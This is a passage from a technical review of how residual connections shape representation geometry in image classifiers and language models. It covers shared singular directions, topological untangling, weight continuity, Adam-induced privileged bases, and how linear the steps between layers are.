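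The lesion results do not settle the matter, since both readings predict them. Following individual coordinates is more informative. Chu, Yang and Tadinada (2017) did this for a 50-layer residual network in a student project, *Visualizing Residual Networks*. They found the nine images that most strongly activated a given channel, meaning one coordinate of the representation measured across the image. For one channel in the last stage, a tandem bicycle appeared in one of the nine images after the first block, six after the second and all nine after the third. They picked that example for its clarity, but several randomly chosen channels also became more selective. One responded to nothing recognisable at first and to parallel lines later, which looks more like a new feature than a refined one. In AlexNet, which has no residual connections, few channels in neighbouring layers shared more than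 one of their top images. The match between channels also broke down between the residual network's own stages, where a learned map replaces the identity shortcut. There, a channel usually had several counterparts in the next stage, which later diverged.

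## Why trained residual layers share directions

Before training, each residual block moves a representation in its own random direction. In many trained networks, the blocks act along the same few directions. These shared directions may appear in how layers respond to their inputs, in their weight matrices, or in the coordinates of the residual stream. None of these guarantees that the layers preserve distances between inputs, even though shared directions can look like a strong form of stable geometry.

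### Equal steps along a line

*Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) studied trained image classifiers through the Jacobian of each block's update, $J_i = \partial f_i/\partial h_i$. A matrix maps its right singular vectors, which are perpendicular input directions, to its left singular vectors, which are perpendicular output directions, and stretches each by a singular value.

Li and Papyan found that blocks at different depths of a trained network had the same top singular vectors. The left singular vectors also matched the right ones, so a block that responds to a direction adds to that same direction. They took the top 30 left and right singular vectors of one block, $U_j$ and $V_j$, and computed $U_j^\top J_i V_j$ for another, which is diagonal if the two blocks share their singular vectors. A clear diagonal appeared for almost every pair of blocks after training, and for none before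 it.

In fully connected networks, the number of shared directions was also limited, because the Jacobians had a rank of at most the number of classes, apart from some much smaller singular values. The largest singular value shrank with depth, and in a network trained on CIFAR-10 it was close to $1/i$ at block $i$ from about the fifth block on. The successive representations of an input were equally spaced along a straight line, as *Deep Residual Networks Learn the Geodesic Curve in the Wasserstein Space* (Gai and Zhang, 2021) had already reported.

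The straight line follows from the other findings. With two classes and a single shared direction $u$, a block computes

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + \frac{1}{i}\,(u\cdot h_i)\,u$$

The first block doubles the component along $u$, the second raises it to three times its original value, and so on. The component grows in proportion to $i$ while the singular value shrinks as $1/i$, so every step has the same length:

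$$h_k = h_1 + (k-1)\,(u\cdot h_1)\,u$$

Li and Papyan found alignment in fully connected and convolutional networks of different depths and widths, on five image datasets with 10 to 100 classes. Test accuracy ranged from 99.6% on MNIST to 30.4% for a fully connected network on CIFAR-100, so alignment does not guarantee an accurate classifier. The alignment disappeared when they removed the skip connections. They tested this with 8 blocks instead of the usual 16, because the 16-block networks failed to train without skip connections.

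To study why training would favour shared directions, Li and Papyan analyse a simplified two-class problem in which the optimiser chooses the Jacobians $J_i$ directly. The score for an input is $w^\top\prod_i(I+J_i)\,\Delta x$, where $\Delta x$ is its offset from the class boundary and $w$ is the final classifier. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, becomes a penalty on the squared entries of $w$ and every $J_i$. Rotating the singular vectors until they all match can raise the correct class's score, never lowers it, and leaves the penalty unchanged. Directions that don't affect the score only add to the penalty, so the best solution drops them.

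Spreading the amplification over many blocks also reduces the sum of squared singular values. To multiply a component by 17, a single block needs a singular value of 16, whose square is 256. Sixteen blocks can do it with singular values of 0.19 each, and their squares sum to 0.60.

This optimum has equal singular values, but the measured ones fall as $1/i$. The falling schedule also multiplies the component by 17 over sixteen blocks, but the squares of its singular values sum to 1.58. Li and Papyan attribute the mismatch to where the Jacobians are evaluated. Their model describes points on the class boundary, where they measured exponential growth, while the $1/i$ pattern holds at training images. The theory therefore explains the shared directions better than it explains the even spacing. They also used a large weight decay, between 0.01 and 0.1, which they say strengthens the effect.

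### Straight paths and changing distances

Parallel, evenly spaced paths can still distort geometry, because different inputs take steps of different lengths, and inputs on opposite sides of the boundary move in opposite directions.

Suppose two equally common classes start at +1 and −1 along $u$, and the inputs also vary with variance 1 along each of ten other directions. Initially, two inputs are typically about 4.5 apart if they belong to the same class and about 4.9 apart if they belong to different classes. After sixteen blocks, the same-class distance is still 4.5, but the different-class distance is 34.

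| Blocks passed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance each point has moved | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Linear CKA with the start | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Angular CKA with the start | 34° | 53° | 65° | 72° |

Every point moves at constant speed, but the cloud's shape changes mostly in the first four blocks. The last block barely affects CKA because the separation between the classes already dominates the score.

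This is a simple version of neural collapse, which often appears late in training a classifier. The spread of each class's representations around their mean shrinks relative to the distance between classes, and the class means spread out until they are equally far apart. Li and Papyan tracked a network for 350 epochs (passes through the training data) and found that residual alignment and neural collapse occurred together.

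The linear example cannot produce the full collapse, because any differences within a class along $u$ also grow seventeenfold and so stay the same size relative to the gap between classes. Removing them requires Jacobians that vary between inputs, which only a nonlinear network has. The collapsed state may still be a natural endpoint of training, since *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) reports that it is globally optimal for those networks.

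Gai and Zhang describe the whole process as optimal transport, which moves one cloud of points onto another with the smallest total squared distance. Each point travels in a straight line at constant speed. They found that residual networks approximate this motion more closely than plain networks do. In their idealised picture, the motion starts at the input data and ends at the collapsed classes.

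In *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2023) instead track how the shape of the whole cloud of points changes from layer to layer, and compare this path with the shortest one between the same endpoints. They found that, across a range of trained architectures, these paths' properties vary systematically with depth and width. The two kinds of straightness need not occur together. In the example above, the path is as short as possible by angular CKA, but its first step covers 34 degrees and its last a small fraction of a degree. If all the points moved together in a straight line, the shape would not change and the path would have zero length.

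Training also does not seem to push blocks towards preserving distances. For the GPT-2 family of language models, *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) measured how far the blocks' Jacobians, including the shortcut, are from orthogonal matrices, which preserve all distances. The gap was 5 to 12 times larger after training than at initialisation, and rose from 0.025 to 0.297 in the smallest model.

### Untangling the classes

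A classifier may have to rearrange its classes as well as move them apart. If one class surrounds another, or the two interlock, no flat boundary can separate them until the network rearranges them.

In *Topology of deep neural networks*, Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020) followed this process in more than 10,000 experiments on networks without residual connections. They used Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, holes, enclosed voids and so on. In one task, a network with three units per layer was trained to pick out five discs in a square. The number of separate pieces in the disc class went 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1, 1 from layer to layer. Nearly every well-trained network reduced each class to a single piece without holes. The early layers mostly changed geometry, and the main topological changes came later.

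ReLU networks simplified the data faster than tanh networks. Naitzat and colleagues say this is because ReLU can send many points to one, while tanh is reversible and in exact arithmetic cannot change topology. They attribute the changes they saw in tanh networks to rounding. Stretching may be another cause, since a reversible stretch was enough to remove the hole in the four-point example. *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026), which adapts the method to networks trained by a different procedure, reduces one source of error by normalising distances at every layer. It still counts holes at a fixed scale, so an uneven stretch could change the count.

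Betti numbers describe each class by itself, so they cannot distinguish two linked rings from two separate ones. Ren and Lim (2026), in *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, instead use the linking number, which counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. They prove that a plain ReLU network with three units per layer cannot make two linked rings separable by a flat boundary, however deep it is.

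The proof takes the network one operation at a time and shows that the rings either stay linked or intersect. An invertible matrix keeps them linked. A matrix that flattens space forces them to intersect, and no later layer can then separate them. ReLU never reverses the order of two values of a coordinate, so each point can slide to its new position without the rings passing through each other, unless they end up intersecting.

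A residual connection removes the obstacle, because

$$|x| = x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The block folds space along a plane, and a few folds can unlink the rings. In experiments with 30 random starts at each depth, plain ReLU networks never got above 92.3% accuracy. Residual networks of the same width averaged 96.6% to 98.5%, and at every depth from 3 to 8 layers at least one run reached 100%.

So the connection that lets a block leave its input unchanged also lets it fold the input if the update is large enough. In the equation above, the update to a negative coordinate is twice the coordinate's size. If the update's Jacobian has singular values below 1 at every input, the block is reversible, so it cannot fold its input. The later blocks in Li and Papyan's networks had top singular values below 1, though only at the training images.

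The obstacle matters less in practice because one extra unit of width avoids it, and some common activation functions, such as GELU, can fold space on their own. Skip connections also had less of an advantage on harder tasks. With ten pairs of linked spheres in five dimensions, the best plain ReLU network reached 87.9%, while the best one with skip connections reached 85.4%.

Ren and Lim found some suggestive evidence in photographs. They projected CIFAR-10 images onto three dimensions and looked for linked loops between classes. Deer and dogs were usually linked, while frogs and ships usually weren't. In eight-layer networks without skip connections, the best activation function that can fold beat the best one that can't by 1.2 percentage points on deer and dogs, but by only 0.1 on frogs and ships. With skip connections, the difference disappeared. Ren and Lim call this evidence correlational,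 and a link in the three-dimensional projection may not exist in the original images.

### Weights that point the same way

Li and Papyan measured how blocks respond to particular inputs. Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, looked for shared directions in the weights themselves. Their main test network has 16 layers of width 256, each computing $h_{l+1} = h_l + \mathrm{ReLU}(W_l h_l)$, and classifies MNIST digits. For each weight matrix they take $v_1$, the input direction that the matrix stretches most. Their continuity score is the average absolute cosine between neighbouring layers:

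$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\left|\cos\!\left(v_1^{(l)},\,v_1^{(l+1)}\right)\right|$$

The absolute value is there because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. Random directions in 256 dimensions score about 0.05.

Jeong and colleagues then removed or replaced parts of the network. They computed the same score for the sum of all gradients over training, which shows whether the training signal pointed the same way at neighbouring layers.

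| Network | Summed gradients | Weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual connection and ReLU | 0.96 | 0.96 | 97.6% |
| Residual connection, no nonlinearity | 0.85 | 0.26 | 90.9% |
| Residual connection, rotation-respecting nonlinearity | 0.48 | 0.44 | 95.7% |
| ReLU, no residual connection | 0.11 | 0.36 | 72.7% |
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.04 | 70.6% |

The rotation-respecting nonlinearity rescales a vector to length 1 and keeps its direction. Rotating a vector before this operation gives the same result as rotating it afterward, which is not true of ReLU.

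The residual connection supplies the common training signal. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss, backpropagation gives

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h_l} = \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial h_{l+1}}\left(I + \frac{\partial f_l}{\partial h_l}\right)$$

The identity term $I$ gives neighbouring layers similar error signals. The gradient of a weight matrix also depends on the layer's input, which the shortcut makes similar across neighbouring layers. In the network with both parts, the gradients scored 0.95 on the first backward pass, before any weight had changed. The weights' score rose from 0.04 to 0.96 as the gradients accumulated.

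*Training Leaves Traces* provides evidence for a related gradient account from a different pattern in the weights. A test that pairs up parts of blocks using only their weights was 100% accurate on a trained 24-layer residual network, but 3% (chance level) on a plain one. Shuffling gradients between blocks during training weakened the pattern by 68%.

### What holds the layers' frames together

A common training signal isn't enough, as the network without a nonlinearity shows. Its summed gradients scored 0.85 but its weights only 0.26. The reason is that a linear network can compute the same function with many different weights. Write each layer as $T_l = I + W_l$ and replace it with

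$$T_l \;\rightarrow\; M_l\,T_l\,M_{l-1}^{-1}$$

where the $M_l$ are any invertible matrices, with the identity at the two ends of the network. The extra matrices cancel when the layers are multiplied together, so the output does not change. For 16 layers of width 256, this leaves about 983,000 directions in which the weights can move without affecting the loss.

If each $M_l$ is a rotation, the representation at layer $l$ becomes $M_l h_l$, so the coordinate frames of a linear network's layers are not fixed relative to one another.

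ReLU removes the freedom to give each layer its own frame. If two neighbouring layers have different frames, the shortcut carries $M_{l-1}h$ forward, but the next layer's frame requires $M_l h$, so the branch has to supply the difference, $(M_l - M_{l-1})h$. A linear branch can absorb this extra term in its weights, but a ReLU branch in general cannot. Rotating one layer's frame against the next therefore changes the function and usually raises the loss, an effect Jeong and colleagues call frame pinning.

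Jeong and colleagues also found that layers can stop sharing directions during training. In a linear residual network with very small starting weights, the continuity score reached 0.99 after one epoch and fell to about 0.19 by epoch 15. By then each layer's main direction had turned 83 to 90 degrees from its position after epoch 1, compared with 15 to 31 degrees in the ReLU network. Between 38% and 86% of the size of each update lay in directions that don't affect the loss. When Jeong and colleagues removed that part of every update, continuity stayed between 0.83 and 0.93 through the epochs when it had originally collapsed. This is good evidence that drift in those directions caused the collapse, although each of these runs used a single random seed.

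Leaky ReLU allows a finer test. It multiplies negative numbers by a fixed slope instead of setting them to zero, so it is nearly linear at a slope of 0.9 and nearly ReLU at 0.1. Continuity rose as the slope fell, from 0.27 at 0.9 to 0.53 at 0.5 and 0.91 at 0.1. The rotation-respecting network is harder to interpret. Its gradients scored only 0.48, and nearly all of that carried over to the weights, so drifting frames are not the main cause of its low score.

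Alignment is not necessary for accuracy. With Adam's adaptive scaling turned off, the residual ReLU network reached 96.8% accuracy, but its continuity was 0.05 because the updates were too small to outweigh the random starting weights. Shrinking the starting weights brought continuity back to 0.96 but cut accuracy to 88.5%. A tanh network and a leaky ReLU network with slope 0.7 had almost equal accuracies (97.0% and 96.5%) but different continuities (0.85 and 0.19).

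Jeong and colleagues made one attempt to find a practical benefit, replacing each pair of neighbouring weight matrices with their average without retraining. The ReLU network lost 6 percentage points of accuracy, the tanh network 19, and the leaky ReLU network 30. This ranking matches the networks' continuity scores, but the networks also differ in other ways, and a single run of each is weak evidence.

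### Reading and writing in transformers

In a transformer layer, some matrices read from the residual stream and others write to it. The query and key matrices determine which tokens an attention head attends to, the value matrix selects what it copies from them, and the output matrix writes the result to the stream. In the gated MLPs of models such as Llama, the gate and up matrices read from the stream and the down matrix writes to it.

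Jeong and colleagues found that these matrices align mainly on the side that faces the stream. For matrices that read, this is the input direction $v_1$. For those that write, it is $u_1$, the corresponding output direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average scores between neighbouring layers were:

| Matrix | Contact with the stream | Continuity on that side |
|---|---|---|
| Query | reads | 0.82 |
| Key | reads | 0.77 |
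| Gate | reads | 0.80 |
| Up | reads | 0.61 |
| Value | reads | 0.13 |
| Output | writes | 0.89 |
| Down | writes | 0.70 |

Random directions would score about 0.01. Four of five other language models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same pattern. In the fifth, Gemma-3-12B, the writing matrices had little common structure. The pattern also failed for the writing matrices in ResNet-50, an image classifier, where continuity was 0.03, compared with 0.59 for the reading matrices.

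Jeong and colleagues attribute the value matrix's low score to the lack of a nonlinearity between it and the output matrix. Without one, multiplying the value matrix by any invertible matrix and the output matrix by its inverse leaves the head's computation unchanged, so the value matrix has no fixed form. To test this explanation, they added a nonlinearity to the values in a small transformer. Input-side continuity rose from 0.20 to 0.33 and output-side continuity from 0.04 to 0.47, with no clear increase in perplexity. In a second test, removing the MLP's activation function lowered the gate matrix's continuity from 0.66 to 0.37.

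The account is less convincing for queries and keys. Attention uses only their dot products, and in a model such as GPT-2 XL, transforming the queries and applying the inverse transpose to the keys leaves these products unchanged. So queries and keys have much the same freedom as values, yet their matrices align. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence here is indirect, because they could not remove the softmax, the nonlinear step that turns the products into attention weights, without changing attention itself.

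### Why aligned weights say little about hidden states

The continuity score compares one direction per matrix. In the MNIST network with ReLU, the main input directions of neighbouring layers had a cosine of 0.96, but the second most important had a cosine of 0.20. The score averaged over all directions, weighted by squared singular values, was 0.25. Neighbouring layers could therefore differ in most of what they do even when continuity is near 1.

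Layers can also read the same direction and write to different ones. In the tanh network, continuity was 0.85 on the input side and 0.06 on the output side. A researcher who knew that every layer read a direction would therefore still not know which directions the layers wrote to in response.

Even perfect alignment on both sides does not determine how the hidden states change. In the two-class example, every block has exactly the same singular vectors, yet CKA with the starting layer drops to 0.31. Conversely, small random updates share no directions, yet each one barely changes the representation. The change depends on the size of the updates and how they differ between inputs, which cannot be determined by comparing weight directions.

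For the pretrained language models, Jeong and colleagues analysed only the weights, so their scores cannot show whether the shared direction carries information about the input text or points towards something nearly constant, such as a massive activation.

### The coordinates of the residual stream

Frame pinning ties the layers to one another, but in a transformer it does not determine the orientation of the whole stream. Every operation reads from the stream and writes to it through a matrix, so one can rotate the stream and adjust all the matrices to match without changing the model's output, apart from a slight complication with some forms of normalisation. The stream should therefore have no privileged basis, meaning no set of coordinates that stands out, and coordinate 1415 should be no more special than any other direction.

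In real models, some coordinates have unusually large values. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280 at a typical layer of a 200-million-parameter model. They also measured kurtosis, which is high when a few values are far larger than the rest. If features point in random directions, the entries of each token's vector should look like draws from a Gaussian, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it dropped to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the vectors.

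LayerNorm, the usual normalisation, might cause the outliers because it treats coordinates individually, but they remained with a version that does not. Rounding errors might also cause them by favouring certain coordinates, but rotating a trained model's weights hardly changed its loss.

Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. In one model, all layers used the same rotation, and the outliers moved from the stream's coordinates to the rotated coordinates in which the layers computed. In another, every read and write had its own rotation, and only small traces of outliers remained. Both models performed about as well as the original, so a transformer does not need privileged coordinates to work well.

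Layers may still need common directions. A layer can learn weights that undo its fixed rotation, so that it reads the same direction in the residual stream as its neighbours. A continuity score calculated from the stored weights would not detect this, because it would compare vectors in unrelated coordinates.

By elimination, the most likely cause was Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models. Adam scales each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's own gradient. For example, if the first gradient is (1, 0.1), Adam moves about equally far in both coordinates, along a line 39 degrees away from the gradient. If the axes were rotated so that one of them lay along the gradient, Adam would follow it exactly. Adam's updates therefore depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored, unlike those of plain gradient descent, which takes the same step however the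 axes are rotated. This dependence also explains how Adam could move the frames of Jeong and colleagues' linear network along directions in which the loss was flat.

Elhage and colleagues only tentatively blamed Adam, but later work supports them. In a follow-up post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) concluded that Adam was the cause. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) introduced OrthoAdam, a variant that rotates the gradients before calculating Adam's running averages, and found that it nearly eliminated the outliers. *S2D* (2026) cites a comparison in which excess kurtosis passed 100 with Adam but stayed much lower with stochastic gradient descent, and concludes that the extreme sizes are mostly artefacts of optimisation.

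*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) instead treats outliers as useful. When a vector has one very large entry, normalisation shrinks all the others, and the paper describes this rescaling as essential for training. The two views are compatible if the model needs a large vector and Adam's coordinates determine its direction. A random rotation would spread a spike of 2,600 over 4,096 coordinates at around 41 each. The kurtosis would fall to about 3, but the vector's length would not change, so normalisation would shrink the rest of the representation as much as before.

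## How close to linear the steps between layers are

Trained layers can share directions and still change the hidden state in complicated ways. In the simplest case, one matrix would describe the step from one layer to the next for every input. A researcher who had found the direction for "French" at layer 10 could multiply it by that matrix to get the matching direction at layer 11. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024) reported in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* that the steps between layers in language models are very close to linear. Much of that closeness comes from the residual connection, and the layers' own updates range from almost perfectly linear to strongly nonlinear.

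### A linearity score of 0.99

Razzhigaev and colleagues took the representations of many tokens before and after each layer, subtracted the means, and fitted a linear map that predicts the later representations from the earlier ones. Their linearity score is the $R^2$ of this fit. The score was close to 0.99 between neighbouring layers in all the decoders (transformers that write text from left to right) they tested, including models from the GPT, OPT, BLOOM and Llama families. They call the score a Procrustes similarity, but the map can be any matrix, not only a rotation or reflection, so distances and angles can change a lot between layers even when the score is 0.99.

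The score fell considerably when they subtracted each layer's input from its output and tried to predict only the update. They point out that the updates are small compared with the stream, and a simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose a token's vector has length 10 and a layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to it. The new vector has length $\sqrt{101}$, and its cosine with the old one is 0.995. The identity map, which predicts no change at all, already explains 100/101 of the squared length, or 99%. It makes no difference whether the update is a linear function of the input, a complicated nonlinear one or random noise. If the best matrix explains a share $r$ of the update, and we ignore the subtraction of means, the score for the whole state is

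$$1 - \frac{1-r}{101}$$

which runs only from 0.990 for a completely unpredictable update to 1 for a perfectly linear one.

High cosine similarity between neighbouring layers can make a layer seem less important than it is. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) finds cosines above 0.95 between neighbouring late layers and classes those layers as "idle", on the grounds that they contribute little new information. But *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) proves that a layer can barely change the cosine and still matter a great deal, because later layers can amplify a small change. Layer 16 of the language model OLMo is an example. Across three models and ten tasks, cosine was a wrong guide to a layer's relevance in 93.8% of cases. However, that figure comes from comparing rankings of 28 layers, where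 exact agreement is hard to reach, and cosine did correlate somewhat with the performance lost when a layer was removed.

A small share of the variance can also carry much of the information the model uses. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that two of GPT-2's 768 dimensions captured 90% of the variance in the residual stream after block 3. When Salfati kept only the highest-variance directions at blocks 3 to 8, perplexity rose from 47 to 145 with 256 directions (about 99.9% of the variance) and to 524 with 64 directions (about 99%). A linear map could therefore score 0.99 and still miss most of what later layers use.

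### How linear the updates are

Seeing what the layers themselves compute requires excluding the residual path. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, did this for the feed-forward networks of three small twelve-block models. For each block, Whipp found the matrix and constant that best predict the feed-forward network's output from its input, then computed $R^2$ on held-out text.

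| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

GPT-2 and Pythia-160m have the same width, depth and activation function, so the differences between them must come from training. Whipp also tested whether the unexplained part consists of products of two input features. Adding a small set of such products usually raised $R^2$ by less than 0.01.

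Replacing a feed-forward network with its fitted matrix shows how much the fit's errors worsen the model's predictions. At block 1, perplexity rose by 1.1 in GPT-2 but by 63 in Pythia. Ranking by $R^2$ is less reliable when the scores are closer together. At block 10, perplexity rose by 12 in Pythia and 5.5 in GPT-2, even though Pythia had the higher $R^2$ (0.86 versus 0.67). Such mismatches are to be expected partly because $R^2$ weights each coordinate by its variance, and one output coordinate in GPT-2's early block has about 100 times the median variance.

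The fitting method also affects the score. When Whipp trained the matrix by gradient descent for 3,000 steps instead of solving for it exactly, GPT-2's block 1 scored 0.25 rather than 0.95, which would make a nearly linear block look strongly nonlinear.

Salfati fitted the update of the whole block, including attention, and got a different result for GPT-2, with $R^2$ near 0.95 at every depth. The two results may be compatible because the scores are calculated differently. Whipp's $R^2$ measures how much of the variation around the mean the fit explains, whereas Salfati's divides the error by the update's total squared size, so a large part that is the same for every token counts as explained. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, Salfati's score rose from 0.17 at the first block to 0.58 at block 15 and 0.93 at the last. The scores in Whipp's table for the small models do not rise steadily with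 depth.

A linear map that fits well on average can still fit a few tokens badly. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that in some layers of OPT-1.3B, the errors were much larger for a few tokens than for the rest. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) trained a gate in GPT-2 and GPT-2 Medium to choose, for each token, between the full feed-forward network and a linear substitute. Most of the computation was nearly linear. The exceptions depended on context, and lists of tokens that needed the full network in one set of texts did not predict which tokens would need it in another ($r = 0.04$ within Wikipedia). Researchers therefore can't list the exceptions in advance and rely on the linear map for all other tokens.

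Another kind of linearity is exact, but it holds for only one input at a time. The function $x^2$ equals $x$ times $x$, so at $x = 3$ it acts as multiplication by 3 and at $x = 5$ as multiplication by 5. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same idea to write a language model's computation on a given prompt as a set of matrices. These matrices help with studying that prompt, and the main singular vectors of the later ones correspond to recognisable words. Each prompt needs its own matrices, so the method doesn't provide a fixed translation between layers.

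### More similar layers, less linear updates

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that average linearity gradually fell in several open models during pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning on narrower tasks raised it by between 0.004 and 0.38 in all 28 combinations of model and task they tried. The two trends may not concern the same quantity, because the fine-tuning figures are for updates alone, while the paper describes the pretraining curve as including the residual part.

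They then tried to influence linearity directly, by adding a penalty to the pretraining loss of small models with the Mistral architecture:

$$\lambda\sum_l \left(1 - \cos(h_l, h_{l-1})\right)$$

One training penalty rewards layers for leaving the direction of the hidden state almost unchanged. Another penalizes the squared distance between the hidden states of neighbouring layers (MSE). The models used to test these penalties were trained on simple stories and synthetic textbooks, and GPT-4 graded the stories they wrote.

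| Model | Penalty | SuperGLUE average | Story grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M parameters | none | 41.10 | 4.86 |
| 150M | MSE, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 41.64 | 5.14 |
| 150M | MSE, $\lambda = 2$ | 40.64 | 5.17 |
| 150M | cosine, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 42.78 | 5.44 |
| 650M | none | 43.33 | 5.39 |
| 650M | cosine, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 46.06 | 6.08 |

SuperGLUE is a set of language-understanding tests. Simple classifiers trained on the 650M model's layers also did better on a story-completion task when the model was trained with the cosine penalty.

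Surprisingly, the cosine penalty made the updates less linear at every layer, so neighbouring layers can become more alike in direction while their updates become harder to predict with a matrix. Razzhigaev and colleagues suggest that a model whose layers must stay similar compensates with more nonlinear processing, though they say this needs further study.

This is one of the few direct tests of whether a more stable hidden state improves performance. The result is favourable, but the evidence is weak. The table gives one score per configuration, with no repeated runs. About a third of the 650M model's SuperGLUE gain comes from one set of yes-or-no questions, on which accuracy rose from 48.5% to 57.5%, still not far from the 50% expected from random guessing. These results don't show whether the penalty would help a model trained at modern scale.

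### GPT-2's first layer is not a small step

The norm-10 example assumes that updates are small, but in GPT-2's first layer they are large. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, fed the model 512 tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary. The average length of the hidden state grew 10.9-fold in the first layer and 110-fold by the last, and the cosine between the embedding and the hidden state at every later layer was close to 0. Predicting that a token's vector doesn't change therefore gives a slightly larger squared error than predicting zero.

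Song and Zhong ran this test to explain a pattern they had found at nearly every layer. They split each hidden state into an overall mean, a part that depends on the token's position, a part that depends on the text, and a remainder. The position parts formed a smooth curve, often a spiral, while the text parts clustered by topic. They conclude that the residual connection, which carries each state forward, can't explain why the pattern persists, because the embeddings change so much in the first layer.

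That conclusion is too strong. Suppose every token starts with a vector of length 1, and the first layer adds the same vector of length 10.9 to all of them, at right angles to each. Their lengths grow about elevenfold and their cosines with the embedding fall to 0.09, just as in GPT-2, but the distances between tokens do not change. Song and Zhong's own decomposition removes such a shared vector by subtracting the mean before looking for the pattern, but the cosine test does not. The test also doesn't measure how much each later step changes the geometry, because it compares later layers only with the embedding. From layer 1 to layer 12 the average length grows about tenfold, or 23% per layer, so the stream could still carry much of its structure from one layer to the next.

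The paper's measurements on other models are better evidence that layers create some of the pattern. BLOOM's input embeddings contain no position information, and the position part grows from about 1% of the size of the centred states there to 14% after the first layer. In Llama 2 it rises from 4% to 15% in the first layer and then stays between 14.6% and 15.4% until the last layer reported. Plausibly, an early layer computes the position signal and the residual stream then preserves it.

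### The Jacobians of trained language models

A fitted matrix describes a layer's effect on a whole set of states, while the Jacobian describes how the layer's output changes when one state changes slightly. In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using 1,000 samples from Wikipedia. Their Jacobians include the residual connection, so $J = I + R$, where $R$ is the Jacobian of the layer's update.

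They report that early layers mostly rotate the stream and late layers are nearly symmetric, so they mainly stretch or shrink it along fixed directions. Their main evidence is a self-alignment score, which measures the overlap between the 64 input directions a layer stretches most and the 64 corresponding output directions. The score is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions. In Llama it rose from 0.04 at layer 2 to 0.70 at layer 29. Rotation is a loose description of the early layers, because a true rotation stretches nothing, while these layers stretch some directions about a million times as much as others.

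They also report that about 98% of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs. Each pair corresponds to a plane in which the matrix rotates as well as stretches. This percentage is weak evidence of learned rotation, because a random real matrix of width $d$ has only about $\sqrt{2d/\pi}$ real eigenvalues. For a width of 4,096, that is about 51, so almost 99% of the eigenvalues are complex without any training.

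Fernando and Guitchounts' abstract calls the change from early to late layers learned rather than architectural. OLMo's developers published its untrained weights, which allows a comparison of self-alignment before and after training:

| OLMo 3 7B | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |

The late layers are nearly symmetric before training, and training makes the other layers less symmetric. The body of the paper therefore attributes the pattern to both architecture and training, which fits the numbers better.

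The late symmetry comes largely from the residual connection. When Fernando and Guitchounts removed the identity from the Jacobian $J$, the self-alignment of the remainder $R$ stayed below about 0.20 at every layer of Llama. The symmetry disappears along with the identity, which suggests that the identity causes it, although they take the result to rule this out. The size of $R$ relative to $J$ falls from 0.96 to 0.52 over the layers. If $R$ does not overlap with the identity, the identity makes up about 7% of the Jacobian's squared size in early layers and 73% in late ones. The norm-10 effect therefore also appears in the Jacobian.

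Multiplying the layers' Jacobians together shows how a small change to the first layer's input affects the last layer's output. The product's effective rank, a measure of how many directions dominate it, is 6.7 in Llama. In OLMo, training lowered it from 326 to about 42. A low effective rank doesn't mean that the other directions are lost, so it doesn't support Fernando and Guitchounts's conclusion that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions survive. For example, a matrix that stretches one direction a hundredfold and leaves 999 others at full length has an effective rank of only 2.5, although it shrinks none of the 1,000 directions.

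Fernando and Guitchounts passed each token through each block by itself, so their method leaves out attention between tokens. They also averaged the 1,000 Jacobians before computing eigenvalues and self-alignment, which hides the variation in the Jacobian across inputs that makes a layer nonlinear.

### Blocks that act along the same directions

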